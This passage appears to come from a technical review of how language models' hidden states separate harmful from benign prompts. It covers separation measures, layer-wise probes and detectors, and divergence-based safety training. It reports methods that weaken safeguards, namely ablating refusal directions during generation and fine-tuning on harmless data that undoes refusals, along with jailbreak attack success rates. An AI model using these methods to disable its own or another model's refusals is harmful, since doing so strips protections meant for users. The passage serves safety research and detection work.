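The means and variances in J are those of the scores along one direction. In the example, J is 16 / 2 = 8. If both classes have the same covariance, the LDA direction maximizes J. A related measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation, and in the example d is 4. Both measures depend only on means and variances, so they can be low even when the groups are separate. If half the harmful prompts scored around −4 and the other half around 4, their mean would be 0, the same as that of the benign prompts, and both measures would be zero.

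The silhouette score works with distances between individual prompts. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the others of its own kind and b its average distance to prompts of the other kind. The prompt's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score is the average over all prompts. It is close to 1 for compact groups that lie far apart and around 0 for mixed ones.

In thousands of dimensions, the silhouette score can be close to zero even when harmful and benign prompts are easy to separate. Suppose the prompts differ along one coordinate as in the example, and 4,095 other coordinates hold unrelated variation with standard deviation 1. Two prompts of the same kind are then about 90.5 apart, and two of different kinds about 90.6. The silhouette score is roughly 0.001, although a probe that uses only the coordinate on which they differ has an AUROC of 0.998.

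Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, found a similar gap in image-recognition networks. They fine-tuned six networks on 15 classes of images and measured how well the hidden layers separated five classes absent from that training. One network, Swin, was 95% accurate on its training classes. When a clustering algorithm grouped the new images by distance, the groups barely matched the true classes, scoring 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear probe trained on labelled examples of the new classes still classified 67% of them correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

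If one scales an SVM's weights so that the training prompts nearest the boundary have w · h + b equal to 1 or −1, its margin is

1 / ‖w‖

The hard margin depends entirely on the few prompts nearest the boundary. A single mislabelled prompt can shrink it, or leave it undefined by making the classes inseparable. In practice, researchers use a soft margin, which allows some prompts to fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, but the result depends on how heavily they penalise those prompts.

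### The Bhattacharyya distance

Anil Kumar Bhattacharyya, a statistician at the Indian Statistical Institute, developed a measure of overlap in the 1940s. If p₁ and p₀ are the probability densities of the harmful and benign prompts, the Bhattacharyya coefficient is

ρ = ∫ √(p₁(x) p₀(x)) dx

The Bhattacharyya coefficient ρ is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The Bhattacharyya distance is D = −ln ρ, which ranges from 0 to infinity.

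What makes it attractive is its link to classification error, which Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, sets out. When the two classes are equally common, the best possible classifier assigns each x to the class with the higher density. It errs whenever x came from the other class, so its error rate is

½ ∫ min(p₁(x), p₀(x)) dx

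The smaller of two positive numbers a and b is never more than √(ab), so replacing the minimum with this square root gives an upper bound of ½ρ = ½e^(−D) on the error.

For two normal distributions in one dimension, the distance has a simple formula:

D = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₀²)) + ½ ln((σ₁² + σ₀²) / (2σ₁σ₀))

In the example, the means are 0 and 4 and both variances are 1. The first term is 16 / 8 = 2 and the second is ½ ln 1 = 0, so D = 2. The error bound is 0.5 × e^(−2), or about 6.8%, which is about three times the true error of 2.3%.

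If the variance of the harmful scores rises to 4, the first term falls to 16 / 20 = 0.8 and the second becomes ½ ln(5/4), about 0.11, so D drops to about 0.91. The bound becomes 20% and the true error about 8.5%. The distance between the centroids is still 4 because neither mean has moved. Herman Chernoff's refinement replaces the square root with the weighting of the two densities that gives the lowest bound, but here it lowers the bound only from 20% to 18%.

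The second term can mislead anyone who plans to use a linear probe. If both means are 0 and the variances are 1 and 100, D is about 0.81, nearly as large as in the last case, but the AUROC along that direction is exactly 0.5. A classifier could do better by flagging extreme scores on both sides, but it would need two thresholds.

In many dimensions, covariance matrices replace the variances, and the second term uses their determinants. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the determinants of the estimated matrices are zero, so the formula cannot be computed. As with LDA, researchers have to simplify, and the result depends on how they do so. For instance, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) apply the distance in *f-GRPO & Beyond* to clusters of safe and harmful prompts in the last layer, which they show in two principal components. In an earlier study, *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence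 Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a distance-based measure of separation correlates negatively with attack success.

### How hidden states can mislead

With enough dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any set of points, however they are labelled. In two dimensions, a straight line can split three points under every possible labelling, provided they don't all lie on one line. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for d + 1 points, provided they don't all lie on one hyperplane. This is because a linear probe has d weights and one constant, so the d + 1 equations w · h + b = y, one for each point, have a solution whatever the labels are.

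In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can perfectly split 4,097 prompts with random labels. A result Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that the chance of a perfect split is still one half with 8,194 prompts. Most experiments on harmful prompts use fewer prompts than that, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is close to meaningless.

A sizeable margin can also appear when the classes don't differ. An SVM can typically separate 1,000 random vectors with randomly assigned labels by a margin of about 1.8 if the vectors have 4,096 coordinates, each with standard deviation 1. In the worked example, where the classes do differ, each class mean is only 2 from the threshold. Margins, like accuracy, should therefore be measured on held-out prompts.

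Plots based on principal component analysis (PCA) can hide a separation because they usually show only the first two components, and harmfulness may not be prominent in either. *Skin-Deep* found that the principal component closest to the difference-of-means direction, which earlier work had linked to refusal, was the third in Llama-3.1-8B and the ninth in Mistral-7B-v0.3. A two-component plot could therefore leave out much of the difference. A false appearance of separation is less of a concern, because groups that a line separates in a PCA plot are also separable in the full space.

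Distances on such plots can be hard to compare, though. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) plots 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts before the model starts reasoning and again before its final answer, and marks the distance between the two groups' centroids in each plot. The groups look much further apart in the second plot, but to compare the distances directly, one would need to know that both plots use the same axes and that the spread within each group hasn't grown along with the distance.

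UMAP, another popular method, is riskier. It distorts the space to keep each point near its closest neighbours, and it preserves larger distances badly. Two clusters can therefore look far apart on a UMAP plot even when the groups are close together in the model. The apparent size of a cluster is also unreliable.

Finally, a model can increase distances without separating the groups any better. If training multiplied every hidden state by ten, the centroids would be ten times as far apart and the SVM margin ten times as wide, but the spread within each group would also be ten times as large, so the groups would overlap as much as before. In the worked example, the measures respond to this change and the earlier ones as follows.

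| Measure | Original example | Both groups 3 lower | Harmful variance 4 | All scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, threshold fixed at 2 | 97.7% | 57.9% | 90.9% | 79.0% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.963 | 0.998 |
| Detection at 1% false positives, threshold reset | 95.3% | 95.3% | 79.9% | 95.3% |
| Distance between means | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Fisher ratio | 8 | 8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.91 | 2.0 |

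The distance between the means is the only measure that does not reflect the growth in overlap when the variance of the harmful prompts rises. It is also the only one that increases tenfold when the separation has not improved.

### Careful measurement in *Skin-Deep*

*Skin-Deep* guards against most of these problems. Its main measurements use 500 harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails and 500 benign ones from Alpaca and a collection of assistant conversations, OASST. The two sets have matching token counts, which rules out length as an explanation. To find a direction, it compares each aligned model with its base model using contrastive PCA:

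v = the unit vector that maximises vᵀ(Σ_aligned − αΣ_base)v

The Σs are the covariance matrices of the two models' hidden states on the same prompts. The coefficient α, set to 100, penalises directions in which the base model's hidden states already vary. The measure of separation is Cohen's d along v.

*Skin-Deep* fitted v on half the prompts and measured d on the other half. Among the fourteen models tested this way, the lowest d was 1.69, for Qwen-2.5-3B. The four models studied most closely scored between 2.71 and 3.23. If the scores for harmful and benign prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 3 would mean an AUROC of 0.98 and an error rate of about 7%. On average, d was only 0.07 higher on the fitting prompts than on the held-out ones, so overfitting explains very little of the separation.

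*Skin-Deep* used a permutation test to compare the groups in the full space rather than along a single direction. The test shuffled the labels 1,000 times and checked how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. In all four closely studied models, the real difference was larger than chance would explain, even after a correction for testing many layers. The paper also scaled every hidden state to length 1 and repeated the PCA. The groups stayed separate, so the separation isn't due only to differences in vector length.

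These checks can't show that harmfulness separates the groups, because the difference in style between AdvBench and Alpaca would also satisfy all of them. The size of d also depends heavily on which tokens are read. With chat formatting, the peak value for Llama-3.1-8B was 7.32 at the last token and 2.89 when averaged over all tokens. This makes d values hard to compare across papers.

*Skin-Deep* tested whether the directions affect behaviour by removing them from the hidden states of six models during generation. In four models, removing at least one of the tested directions clearly reduced refusals, while removing a random direction changed little. The direction that worked differed between models. Gemma-2-9B had a held-out d of 2.88, yet none of the removals clearly lowered its refusal rate, which started at 96%.

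The main aim was to predict alignment fragility, meaning how easily later changes to a model undo its refusals. *Skin-Deep* combines its measurements into one score:

GFS = Σ (l/L) |d(l)| (1 − |c(l)|)

The sum runs over all L layers, and c(l) is the cosine between the contrastive direction and the difference-of-means direction. Strong separation raises the score, especially in late layers, unless the separation lies along the difference-of-means direction. A high score is supposed to indicate fragility, so by this measure a large separation does not in itself suggest that a model is safe.

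*Skin-Deep* then fine-tuned seven models on up to 200 harmless Alpaca examples. Before fine-tuning, five of them complied with at most 10% of harmful requests. Gemma had the lowest score of these five. After 200 examples, it complied with an average of 68% of harmful requests over three runs, while the other four complied with all of them. *Skin-Deep* concludes that hidden-state geometry can complement tests of refusal, but does not present the score as a calibrated forecast.

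The evidence for even this conclusion is weak. If the score were unrelated to fragility, the lowest-scoring of five models would still be the most robust one time in five by chance. Gemma's advantage also appeared only at the end of the range. After 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples, it had complied with every harmful request too.

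## Where in the network harmful and benign prompts come apart

At the embedding layer, the last token's hidden state contains no information about whether the prompt is harmful, but a few layers later a probe can usually detect harmfulness. Researchers fit a separate probe or harm direction at every layer to see how the difference between harmful and benign prompts develops.

### The rise along the harm direction

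Mohammad and Bayazıt measured the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and each layer's LDA direction in four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B). In Llama, the cosine stays near zero until about layer 8 of 32. It then rises through the middle layers for harmful prompts and ends at around 0.4 or higher, but stays flat or fluctuates around zero for benign prompts. The other three models show the same pattern, which Mohammad and Bayazıt call harmfulness propagation dynamics.

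The rise in cosine means that the harm-related component makes up a growing share of the hidden state. At a cosine of 0.4, it accounts for 16% of the squared length. Because each layer has its own direction, the rise doesn't represent movement along one fixed line. The cosine also rises less smoothly for individual prompts than for the average. For direct harmful requests, the consistency index of 0.79 means that the cosine fails to rise in about a fifth of the steps from one layer to the next. The benign average of 0.49 is about what coin flips would give.

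Some harms stand out in earlier layers than others. Mohammad and Bayazıt define the onset layer as the first layer where a prompt's cosine exceeds the 90th percentile in the training data. In Llama, the average onset is layer 7.4 for jailbreaks, 9.1 for violence, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. They argue that the cosine rises steadily for jailbreaks because these prompts hide their intent at first and reveal it gradually. But the intent is revealed across the words of the prompt, and the last token can draw on all of them from the first attention step. Well-hidden intent should also show up late, yet jailbreaks have the earliest onset. Early layers may be responding to the distinctive style of jailbreaks.

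The detector built on this pattern, HERALD, reduces each prompt's sequence of cosines to seven numbers, including the final cosine, the total rise and the onset layer. A tiny neural network then classifies them. After training on WildGuardMix, a labelled collection of plain and jailbreak prompts, HERALD reached an average F1 of 86.3 on eight collections with Llama, 86.3 with Mistral, 89.3 with OLMo2 and 84.7 with Qwen3. The best of four guard models averaged 87.8, so only the OLMo2 version beat it. Mohammad and Bayazıt also restricted the detector to parts of the network, or changed what it read:

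| What the detector uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–10 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Layers 11–21 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Layers 22–32 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| All layers, random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| All layers, first token instead of last | 80.6 | 79.3 | 82.4 |

The detector in the bottom row reads the hidden state of the first token and scores about 80. This is surprising because the first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. A detector therefore seems able to reach that score with hardly any information about the prompt. One possible reason is that some of the test collections, such as HarmBench, consist of harmful prompts, so a detector that flags nearly everything does well on them. The first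 ten layers improve little on the first-token score, and most of the separation is available by the middle third of the network. Using every layer adds only about one point to the score of the best single layer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroBreak*, measured a similar increase with ordinary linear probes, training one per layer on 3,600 examples and testing it on 400 others. Accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones, far more than chance variation in 400 examples would explain. However, their data came from harmful questions rewritten by various jailbreak methods. If the labels mark which attacks succeeded, the rise in accuracy shows where the model forms its response, not where it detects that a prompt is harmful.

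Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested whether the harm direction affects behaviour at the layer where the cosine rises fastest, typically between layers 14 and 18. They removed the direction at that layer while the models processed 200 jailbreak prompts they would normally refuse. Llama's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing the direction at layer 4 lowered it only to 89.0%, and at layer 30 only to 88.0%. These results suggest that the middle layers matter most for refusal, although the experiment did not include a control that removed a random direction at the same middle layer. Shah and colleagues had found almost no effect from removing their own harm direction in the same model, so the result depends on which direction one removes.

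### Position matters more than movement

A harmful prompt's cosine rises, but is the rise itself informative, or only the level it reaches? Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, separated the two in nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer they computed signed margins, which are positive on the benign side of a boundary and negative on the harmful side. The simplest compares a prompt's distances to the two class means:

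m(l) = ‖h(l) − μ₁(l)‖ − ‖h(l) − μ₀(l)‖

In the earlier two-number example, the harmful mean was (2.5, 1.5) and the benign mean was (0.5, 0.5). A prompt at (2, 0.5) is 1.12 from the harmful mean and 1.5 from the benign mean, so its margin is 1.12 − 1.5 = −0.38, which puts it on the harmful side. Sim and Park also computed a second margin from the eight nearest training prompts of each kind and a third from a logistic regression. They summarised each margin's values across the layers in 13 numbers, then used a final logistic regression to classify the prompt from the resulting 39 numbers.

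On seven benchmarks, the full set of summaries gave an AUROC of 0.955. Summaries of position, such as the lowest margin and the share of layers with a negative margin, gave 0.954 on their own. Summaries of movement towards the harmful side gave 0.900, and summaries of the path's shape, such as where it first crosses the boundary, gave 0.851.

This seems to conflict with Mohammad and Bayazıt's emphasis on the rise, partly because Sim and Park define position to include the net change from the first layer to the last. In HERALD, too, the final cosine alone gives nearly the same F1 with Llama as all seven numbers (84.7 compared with 86.3).

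In Sim and Park's tests, a probe that combined layers detected 75.0% of harmful prompts at a threshold that flagged 5% of benign ones, while the best single layer detected 68.6%. AUROC understates this benefit, because the single layer's score of 0.941 was only slightly below the combined probe's.

They then trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, holding out each benchmark in turn. The mean AUROC fell to 0.898 for the combined probe and 0.842 for the best single layer. They had designated three of the benchmarks, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, as hard in advance. On these, the class-mean margins alone had the highest AUROC, at 0.837, compared with 0.825 for the logistic regression margins and 0.821 for everything combined. On benchmarks included in training, the class means had done worse than logistic regression, at 0.883 against 0.950.

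To find out why, Sim and Park divided the gap between the mean margins of harmful and benign prompts by their spread, which gives the square root of the Fisher ratio. In the late layers, this measure was 2.80 for logistic regression on its training prompts and 1.05 for the method based on class means. On the hard benchmarks left out of training, it was 0.85 for logistic regression and 0.96 for class means. Logistic regression has thousands of weights and can exploit peculiarities of its training prompts more than class means can, and that part of its advantage disappears on new prompts. Still, the two methods differ little in AUROC on the hard benchmarks, and no method exceeded 0.77 on BeaverTails, perhaps because its labels describe answers rather than prompts.

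### Which layers a detector selects

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, let the training data decide which layers to use. Their Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator also starts from the class means, which they call prototypes, but measures the Mahalanobis distance to each:

d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, as in LDA, so differences in noisy directions count for less. The method turns the distances at each layer into a probability that the prompt is harmful, and the final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. Training penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero and drops those layers.

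In all the models, a small subset of layers worked better than either a single layer or the full stack. The largest weights went to intermediate layers in Mistral and to the final layers in OLMo2. HERALD likewise did best with the middle third of layers in Mistral and the last third in OLMo2. Since the two methods differ in almost everything except the training collection, this difference between the models is probably real.

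The choice of distance mattered more than the number of layers. With several layers, replacing Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis distance raised average F1 by 4 to 7 points. With Mahalanobis distance, using several layers instead of only the last added 0.6 to 3.4 points. These results don't necessarily contradict Sim and Park's finding that plain class means hold up best on hard benchmarks, even though most of Chrabąszcz and colleagues' test collections were also absent from training. F1, unlike AUROC, depends on a fixed threshold, and the Mahalanobis classifier still relies on class means. Neither study used AUROC to compare Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances on unfamiliar prompts, which would help settle whether the findings conflict.

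The moderator's average F1 was 88.3 with Llama, 87.6 with Mistral, 90.2 with OLMo2 and 86.0 with Qwen3. These scores are one to two points above HERALD's on the same eight collections, but the difference isn't enough to rank the two methods, because comparable baselines also scored two to three points higher in Chrabąszcz and colleagues' tests.

Comparisons with guard models are even less certain. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, averages 87.8 according to Mohammad and Bayazıt but 79.6 according to Chrabąszcz and colleagues. Mohammad and Bayazıt may have mislabelled their guard models, because their scores for a different one, from the Aegis project, are within two points of Chrabąszcz and colleagues' scores for Llama Guard 3 on every collection.

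### How much comes from pretraining

Zhou and colleagues' probes worked about as well on base models as on aligned ones, and part of that success might not depend on pretraining. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi traced harm directions through the checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and found that AUROC was very high even before any training. They used layer 15 at every checkpoint because it had the highest AUROC in the finished Instruct model.

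The curves for the seven kinds of harm, including drug abuse and privacy violation, rose and fell almost together. If the scores depended on what the model had learned about each harm, the curves would probably differ more.

Pace and colleagues attribute the early scores mainly to an easy comparison set, since the harmful and benign prompts use different words. Even an untrained network carries traces of those words in its hidden states, because attention with random weights spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens. A hidden state near the end of the prompt is then roughly an average of the prompt's words.

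For violence and privacy, AUROC stayed near its maximum in the untrained network even after the rewording, so vocabulary wasn't the only cue. On the test sets with matched sentence structure, the untrained network was near chance and AUROC rose fairly steadily with training. When the benign prompts were paraphrased so that their structure differed again, AUROC was once more high early in training. Pretraining therefore does produce a separation that an untrained network lacks, but an ordinary test against Alpaca can't measure its size.

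Pace and colleagues found that post-training changed the harm direction more than any other training stage they sampled. The largest shift came between the base model and the first checkpoint trained on example answers, and it mostly persisted into the Instruct model. They also added harm directions from several checkpoints to the Instruct model's hidden states. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onward changed the model's refusal rate predictably, and those from post-training had a much stronger effect.

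Later training also seems to help a detector generalise. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained their moderator on base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. The base models did well on prompts from WildGuardMix, the training collection, but their scores dropped more than those of the instruction-tuned models on the other seven collections. A test that uses only familiar prompts can therefore make pretraining look sufficient, even when the aligned model separates harmful from benign prompts more generally.

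### Before reasoning and before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can read the hidden states both just before the reasoning begins and just before the final answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* compares these two points in GPT-oss-20B and in versions of Llama-8B and Qwen-14B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In its PCA plots of the last layer, harmful and benign prompts partly overlap before the reasoning and are clearly separated before the answer. The plots for the two stages share the same axes, so distances can be compared between them, although the spread of the points may have grown too.

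Cosine similarities lead to the same conclusion. In the deeper layers, the hidden states of harmful and benign prompts are much less similar before the answer than before the reasoning. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning, which usually rewards a safe final answer and gives little direct feedback on the steps before it. The explanation could also be simpler. By the time a model starts its answer, it can normally attend to a page or more of its own reasoning. If that reasoning includes a remark that the request is dangerous, the hidden states will differ more even if training has had no such effect.

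Harmfulness may still be easy to detect before the reasoning when a two-component plot shows weak separation. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested their moderator on Qwen3 reasoning models, using either the last token of the prompt or the token that ends the reasoning. Using the later token improved F1 by at most 0.5 points, and in the smaller models the prompt token was better. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that HERALD, which reads the prompt before any reasoning, had an average F1 only 1.3 points lower for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. The models differ between the studies, though, so the comparison isn't exact.

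### Why the best layer varies

The contrast between Mistral and OLMo2 shows that no single layer number works for every model. Even within one model, the best layer depends on which tokens the probe reads. A probe that averages over all tokens has access to the prompt's words from the embeddings onward, so it may do well in the first layers. The last token has to collect that information through attention first. In the final layers, the last token's hidden state also determines the first word of the reply, so a separation there may partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. This could mislead a probe meant to detect harmfulness when a jailbreak works or when the model wrongly refuses a borderline prompt.

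The choice of prompts also matters. Shallow layers are enough to separate harmful from benign prompts that differ in vocabulary, as the untrained Olmo network shows, but prompts that share their wording require more processing. The kind of harm matters too, since social stereotypes emerge about twelve layers later than jailbreaks in Llama. A test set with many stereotypes would therefore favour later layers. Even within XSTest, Tsatsos's choice of layer varied with the training prompts.

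Many layers perform almost equally well, and small differences between them may be due to chance. With Llama, HERALD scored 85.9 using the eight layers that did best on validation prompts and 86.3 using all 32. Combining several layers is therefore safer than searching for the best one. It is also safer to choose them using validation prompts that resemble those the detector will receive in use.

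## How ordinary safety training widens the separation

Most alignment methods use losses that depend only on how likely the model is to give good and bad answers, with no term for the hidden states. Yet after such training, the last-layer hidden states of harmful and benign prompts are usually further apart than they were in the base model.

### From the answer back to the prompt

At the last layer, the hidden state h of the prompt's last token determines the first token of the reply. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector u, which is the same for every prompt, and its score is u · h (apart from a final rescaling of h). After the softmax, the log-odds of starting with "Sorry" rather than "Sure" are therefore

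ln(p(Sorry) / p(Sure)) = (u_Sorry − u_Sure) · h

Suppose a model starts its replies with "Sorry" and "Sure" equally often, whether the prompt is harmful or benign, so the log-odds of "Sorry" over "Sure" are 0 for both prompts. Training then makes it start with "Sorry" 99% of the time after the harmful prompt and with "Sure" 99% of the time after the benign one, which changes the log-odds to 4.6 and −4.6. Because the u vectors are the same for both prompts, the two hidden states have to move apart along u_Sorry − u_Sure.

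This argument is weaker for the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in all layers, so the intermediate layers may change, but the last few layers could produce the whole effect by amplifying a small difference that already exists in earlier layers. Even in the last layer, the representations of the two prompts need not differ at the last token if both replies start with "I" and diverge only at the next word.

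### Alignment as divergence estimation

In their 2025 paper, Haldar and colleagues give a theoretical account of why alignment separates prompts. They start from two distributions of prompt-answer pairs. In the aligned distribution D⁺ the answers are safe or preferred, and in the unaligned distribution D⁻ they are unsafe or less preferred. An f-divergence measures how much two distributions P and Q, with densities p and q, differ:

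D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(p/q)]

E_Q is the average over samples from Q, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. Different choices of f give different divergences, including total variation, Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler (KL).

For text, nobody knows p and q. The variational form of the divergence replaces them with a search over scoring functions T:

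D_f(P‖Q) = max over T of { E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)] }

where f*(u) is the largest value of ut − f(t) over all t. By this definition, f(t) is at least ut − f*(u) for every u, so no T can push the expression above the true divergence. The best T reaches it, by giving each pair the score f′(p/q). Estimating the divergence therefore takes only samples and a good scoring function, and the best scoring function reveals how much more common each pair is in P than in Q.

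In alignment, the model itself supplies the scoring function. Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref the same probability before training. The implicit reward

r_θ(x, y) = β ln(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

measures how much more likely training has made the answer, with β a positive constant. Putting T = g(r_θ), for an increasing function g, and reversing the sign gives a loss:

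L(θ) = −E_D⁺[g(r_θ)] + E_D⁻[f*(g(r_θ))]

Lowering this loss makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, as any alignment method does. Its lowest possible value is −D_f(D⁺‖D⁻), so training a model to that minimum also estimates the divergence.

Haldar and colleagues show that two existing methods fit this scheme. KTO and BCO both learn from single answers marked good or bad. At its minimum, KTO's loss gives the total variation between D⁺ and D⁻, and BCO's gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also propose a new method, KLDO, which estimates the KL divergence with a closely related variational form:

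L(θ) = −E_D⁺[r_θ] + ln E_D⁻[exp(r_θ)]

The choice of divergence matters most when D⁺ and D⁻ are already far apart. Suppose 90% of the answers to a harmful prompt are refusals in D⁺ and 10% in D⁻, and compare this with 99% and 1%:

| Method | Divergence D | Lowest loss | D at 90% and 10% | D at 99% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Total variation | 1 − D | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| BCO | Jensen–Shannon | ln 4 − 2D | 0.37 | 0.64 |
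| KLDO | Kullback–Leibler | −D | 1.76 | 4.50 |

Total variation can't exceed 1, so it barely reflects the change, but the KL divergence has no maximum. DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, has its own divergence, which has no simple formula. According to Haldar and colleagues, this divergence follows an S-shaped curve and levels off when the distributions are far apart. They give this as the reason DPO does comparatively badly at safety training.

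### How the optimum sorts prompts

For a method with a property that Haldar and colleagues call alignment consistency, the best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) h(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here R is the ratio of the answer's density in D⁺ to its density in D⁻, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The function h never decreases and isn't constant, so training shifts probability towards answers that are more typical of D⁺ than of D⁻. For KLDO with β = 1, h(R) is R.

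For the harmful prompt with 90% refusals in D⁺ and 10% in D⁻, R is 9 for a refusal and 1/9 for compliance. If a model refuses half the time before training, its odds of refusing this prompt go from 1:1 to 81:1, so it now refuses 98.8% of the time. For a benign prompt with the percentages reversed, it refuses 1.2% of the time. Before training, you couldn't tell from a refusal which prompt the model had received. Afterwards, if both prompts are equally common, 98.8% of refusals are to the harmful one. In this sense the model implicitly classifies prompts by safety, although nobody gave it safety labels for prompts.

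The result assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the optimum, that training reaches it, and that there is enough data for sample averages to match the true distributions. Haldar and colleagues did not prove alignment consistency for DPO. For KTO, h is a step function, so the optimum separates good answers from bad ones but does not reflect degrees of safety.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem describes only the probabilities of answers. Two models with identical answer probabilities would both satisfy it even if one separated the prompts at layer 10 and the other only at layer 32. The theorem also describes the optimum on the training distribution, so it does not establish what happens to prompts unlike those in training. It gives good reason to expect separation near the output for familiar prompts, but much less reason to expect it in earlier layers or for unfamiliar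 prompts.

### Why compliance–refusal data work better

Ordinary preference data contain two answers to each prompt, one of which people liked better. For a benign prompt, both answers usually comply, and one is just more helpful or better written. In compliance–refusal data, the good answer complies with a benign prompt and refuses a harmful one, while the bad answer does the opposite. A model therefore can't do well by becoming more or less willing to refuse in general, and has to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones.

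In the earlier example, with compliance–refusal data, the best guess from a single answer about whether the prompt was harmful is right 98.8% of the time. If the data for the benign prompt instead contain as many refusals among the good answers as among the bad ones, R is 1 for both kinds of answer. Training then doesn't change how the model responds to the benign prompt, which it still refuses half the time, and the best guess is right only 74% of the time. Haldar and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of the correct safety label is above one half with either kind of data and at least as high with compliance–refusal data.

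The experiments measured separation by the Bhattacharyya distance, defined earlier. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a distance of 9.19 and an overall robustness score of 92.0 when trained on compliance–refusal data, compared with 3.34 and 60.8 when trained on preference data. Compliance–refusal data also gave the higher values for a Llama 3.2 model, but the distance rose only from 4.53 to 5.75, while the robustness score tripled from 31.1 to 95.0. Most of Llama's gain in robustness probably didn't come from the additional separation, at least as this distance measures it.

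### Separation and attack success

Haldar and colleagues compared DPO, KTO, BCO and KLDO on five models with up to about 7 billion parameters. KLDO had the best average rank, 1.4 out of 4, followed closely by BCO at 1.6, and DPO came last at 3.8. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they report these distances and attack success rates on AdvBench and SALAD, a broader safety benchmark:

| Method | Bhattacharyya distance | AdvBench | SALAD |
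|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.10 | 4.62% | 59.13% |
| KTO | 4.25 | 0.96% | 56.90% |
| KLDO | 9.19 | 0.19% | 49.78% |
| BCO | 11.77 | 0.58% | 45.42% |

On SALAD, attack success falls every time the distance rises. Across all the models, the correlation between the two is −0.82, so a linear fit would account for about two thirds of the variation in attack success.

If the correlation covers four methods on five models, it is based on 20 points. If those points were independent, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to −0.9, but they aren't, because models with the same starting weights tend to resemble each other. The correlation is good evidence that the distance can help rank models after this kind of training. It is much weaker evidence that separation causes robustness, because a more effective training method could increase both independently.

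The distance and the attack success rate also overlap somewhat in what they measure. The distance is calculated from the last token's hidden state in the last layer, so it may mainly reflect how differently the model starts its replies to harmful and benign prompts. That difference is probably related to whether attacks succeed.

Lin and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks moved harmful prompts further towards the centre of the harmless ones than failed jailbreaks did, so a wider gap might make jailbreaks less likely to succeed. But 45% of the SALAD attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded even though its gap was already wide enough to tell plain prompts apart. The distance of 11.77 implies that the best classifier would misclassify at most about 4 plain prompts in a million.

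### Training on the model's own answers

The methods described so far train the model on a fixed set of answers. In on-policy methods, the model writes new answers during training, and a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences, scores them. In GRPO, a common on-policy method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely.

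In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar and colleagues extend the divergence account to this setting. Their f-GRPO treats above-average answers as samples from D⁺ and below-average ones as samples from D⁻. A hybrid method, f-HAL, combines it with the earlier loss on fixed data:

L_f-HAL = λ L_supervised + (1 − λ) L_f-GRPO

At λ = 1 the training is entirely supervised and at λ = 0 entirely on-policy. They trained the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters at λ = 0, ½ and 1, using six different divergences each time. The supervised part used compliance–refusal data. Averaged over the six divergences, their results were:

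| Training | Distance, 1.5B | SALAD, 1.5B | Distance, 7B | SALAD, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.7 | 96.6% | 4.6 | 66.5% |
| f-GRPO (λ = 0) | 4.2 | 65.8% | 5.1 | 57.7% |
| Hybrid (λ = ½) | 13.7 | 44.5% | 13.3 | 31.5% |
| Supervised (λ = 1) | 15.2 | 40.4% | 12.2 | 35.5% |

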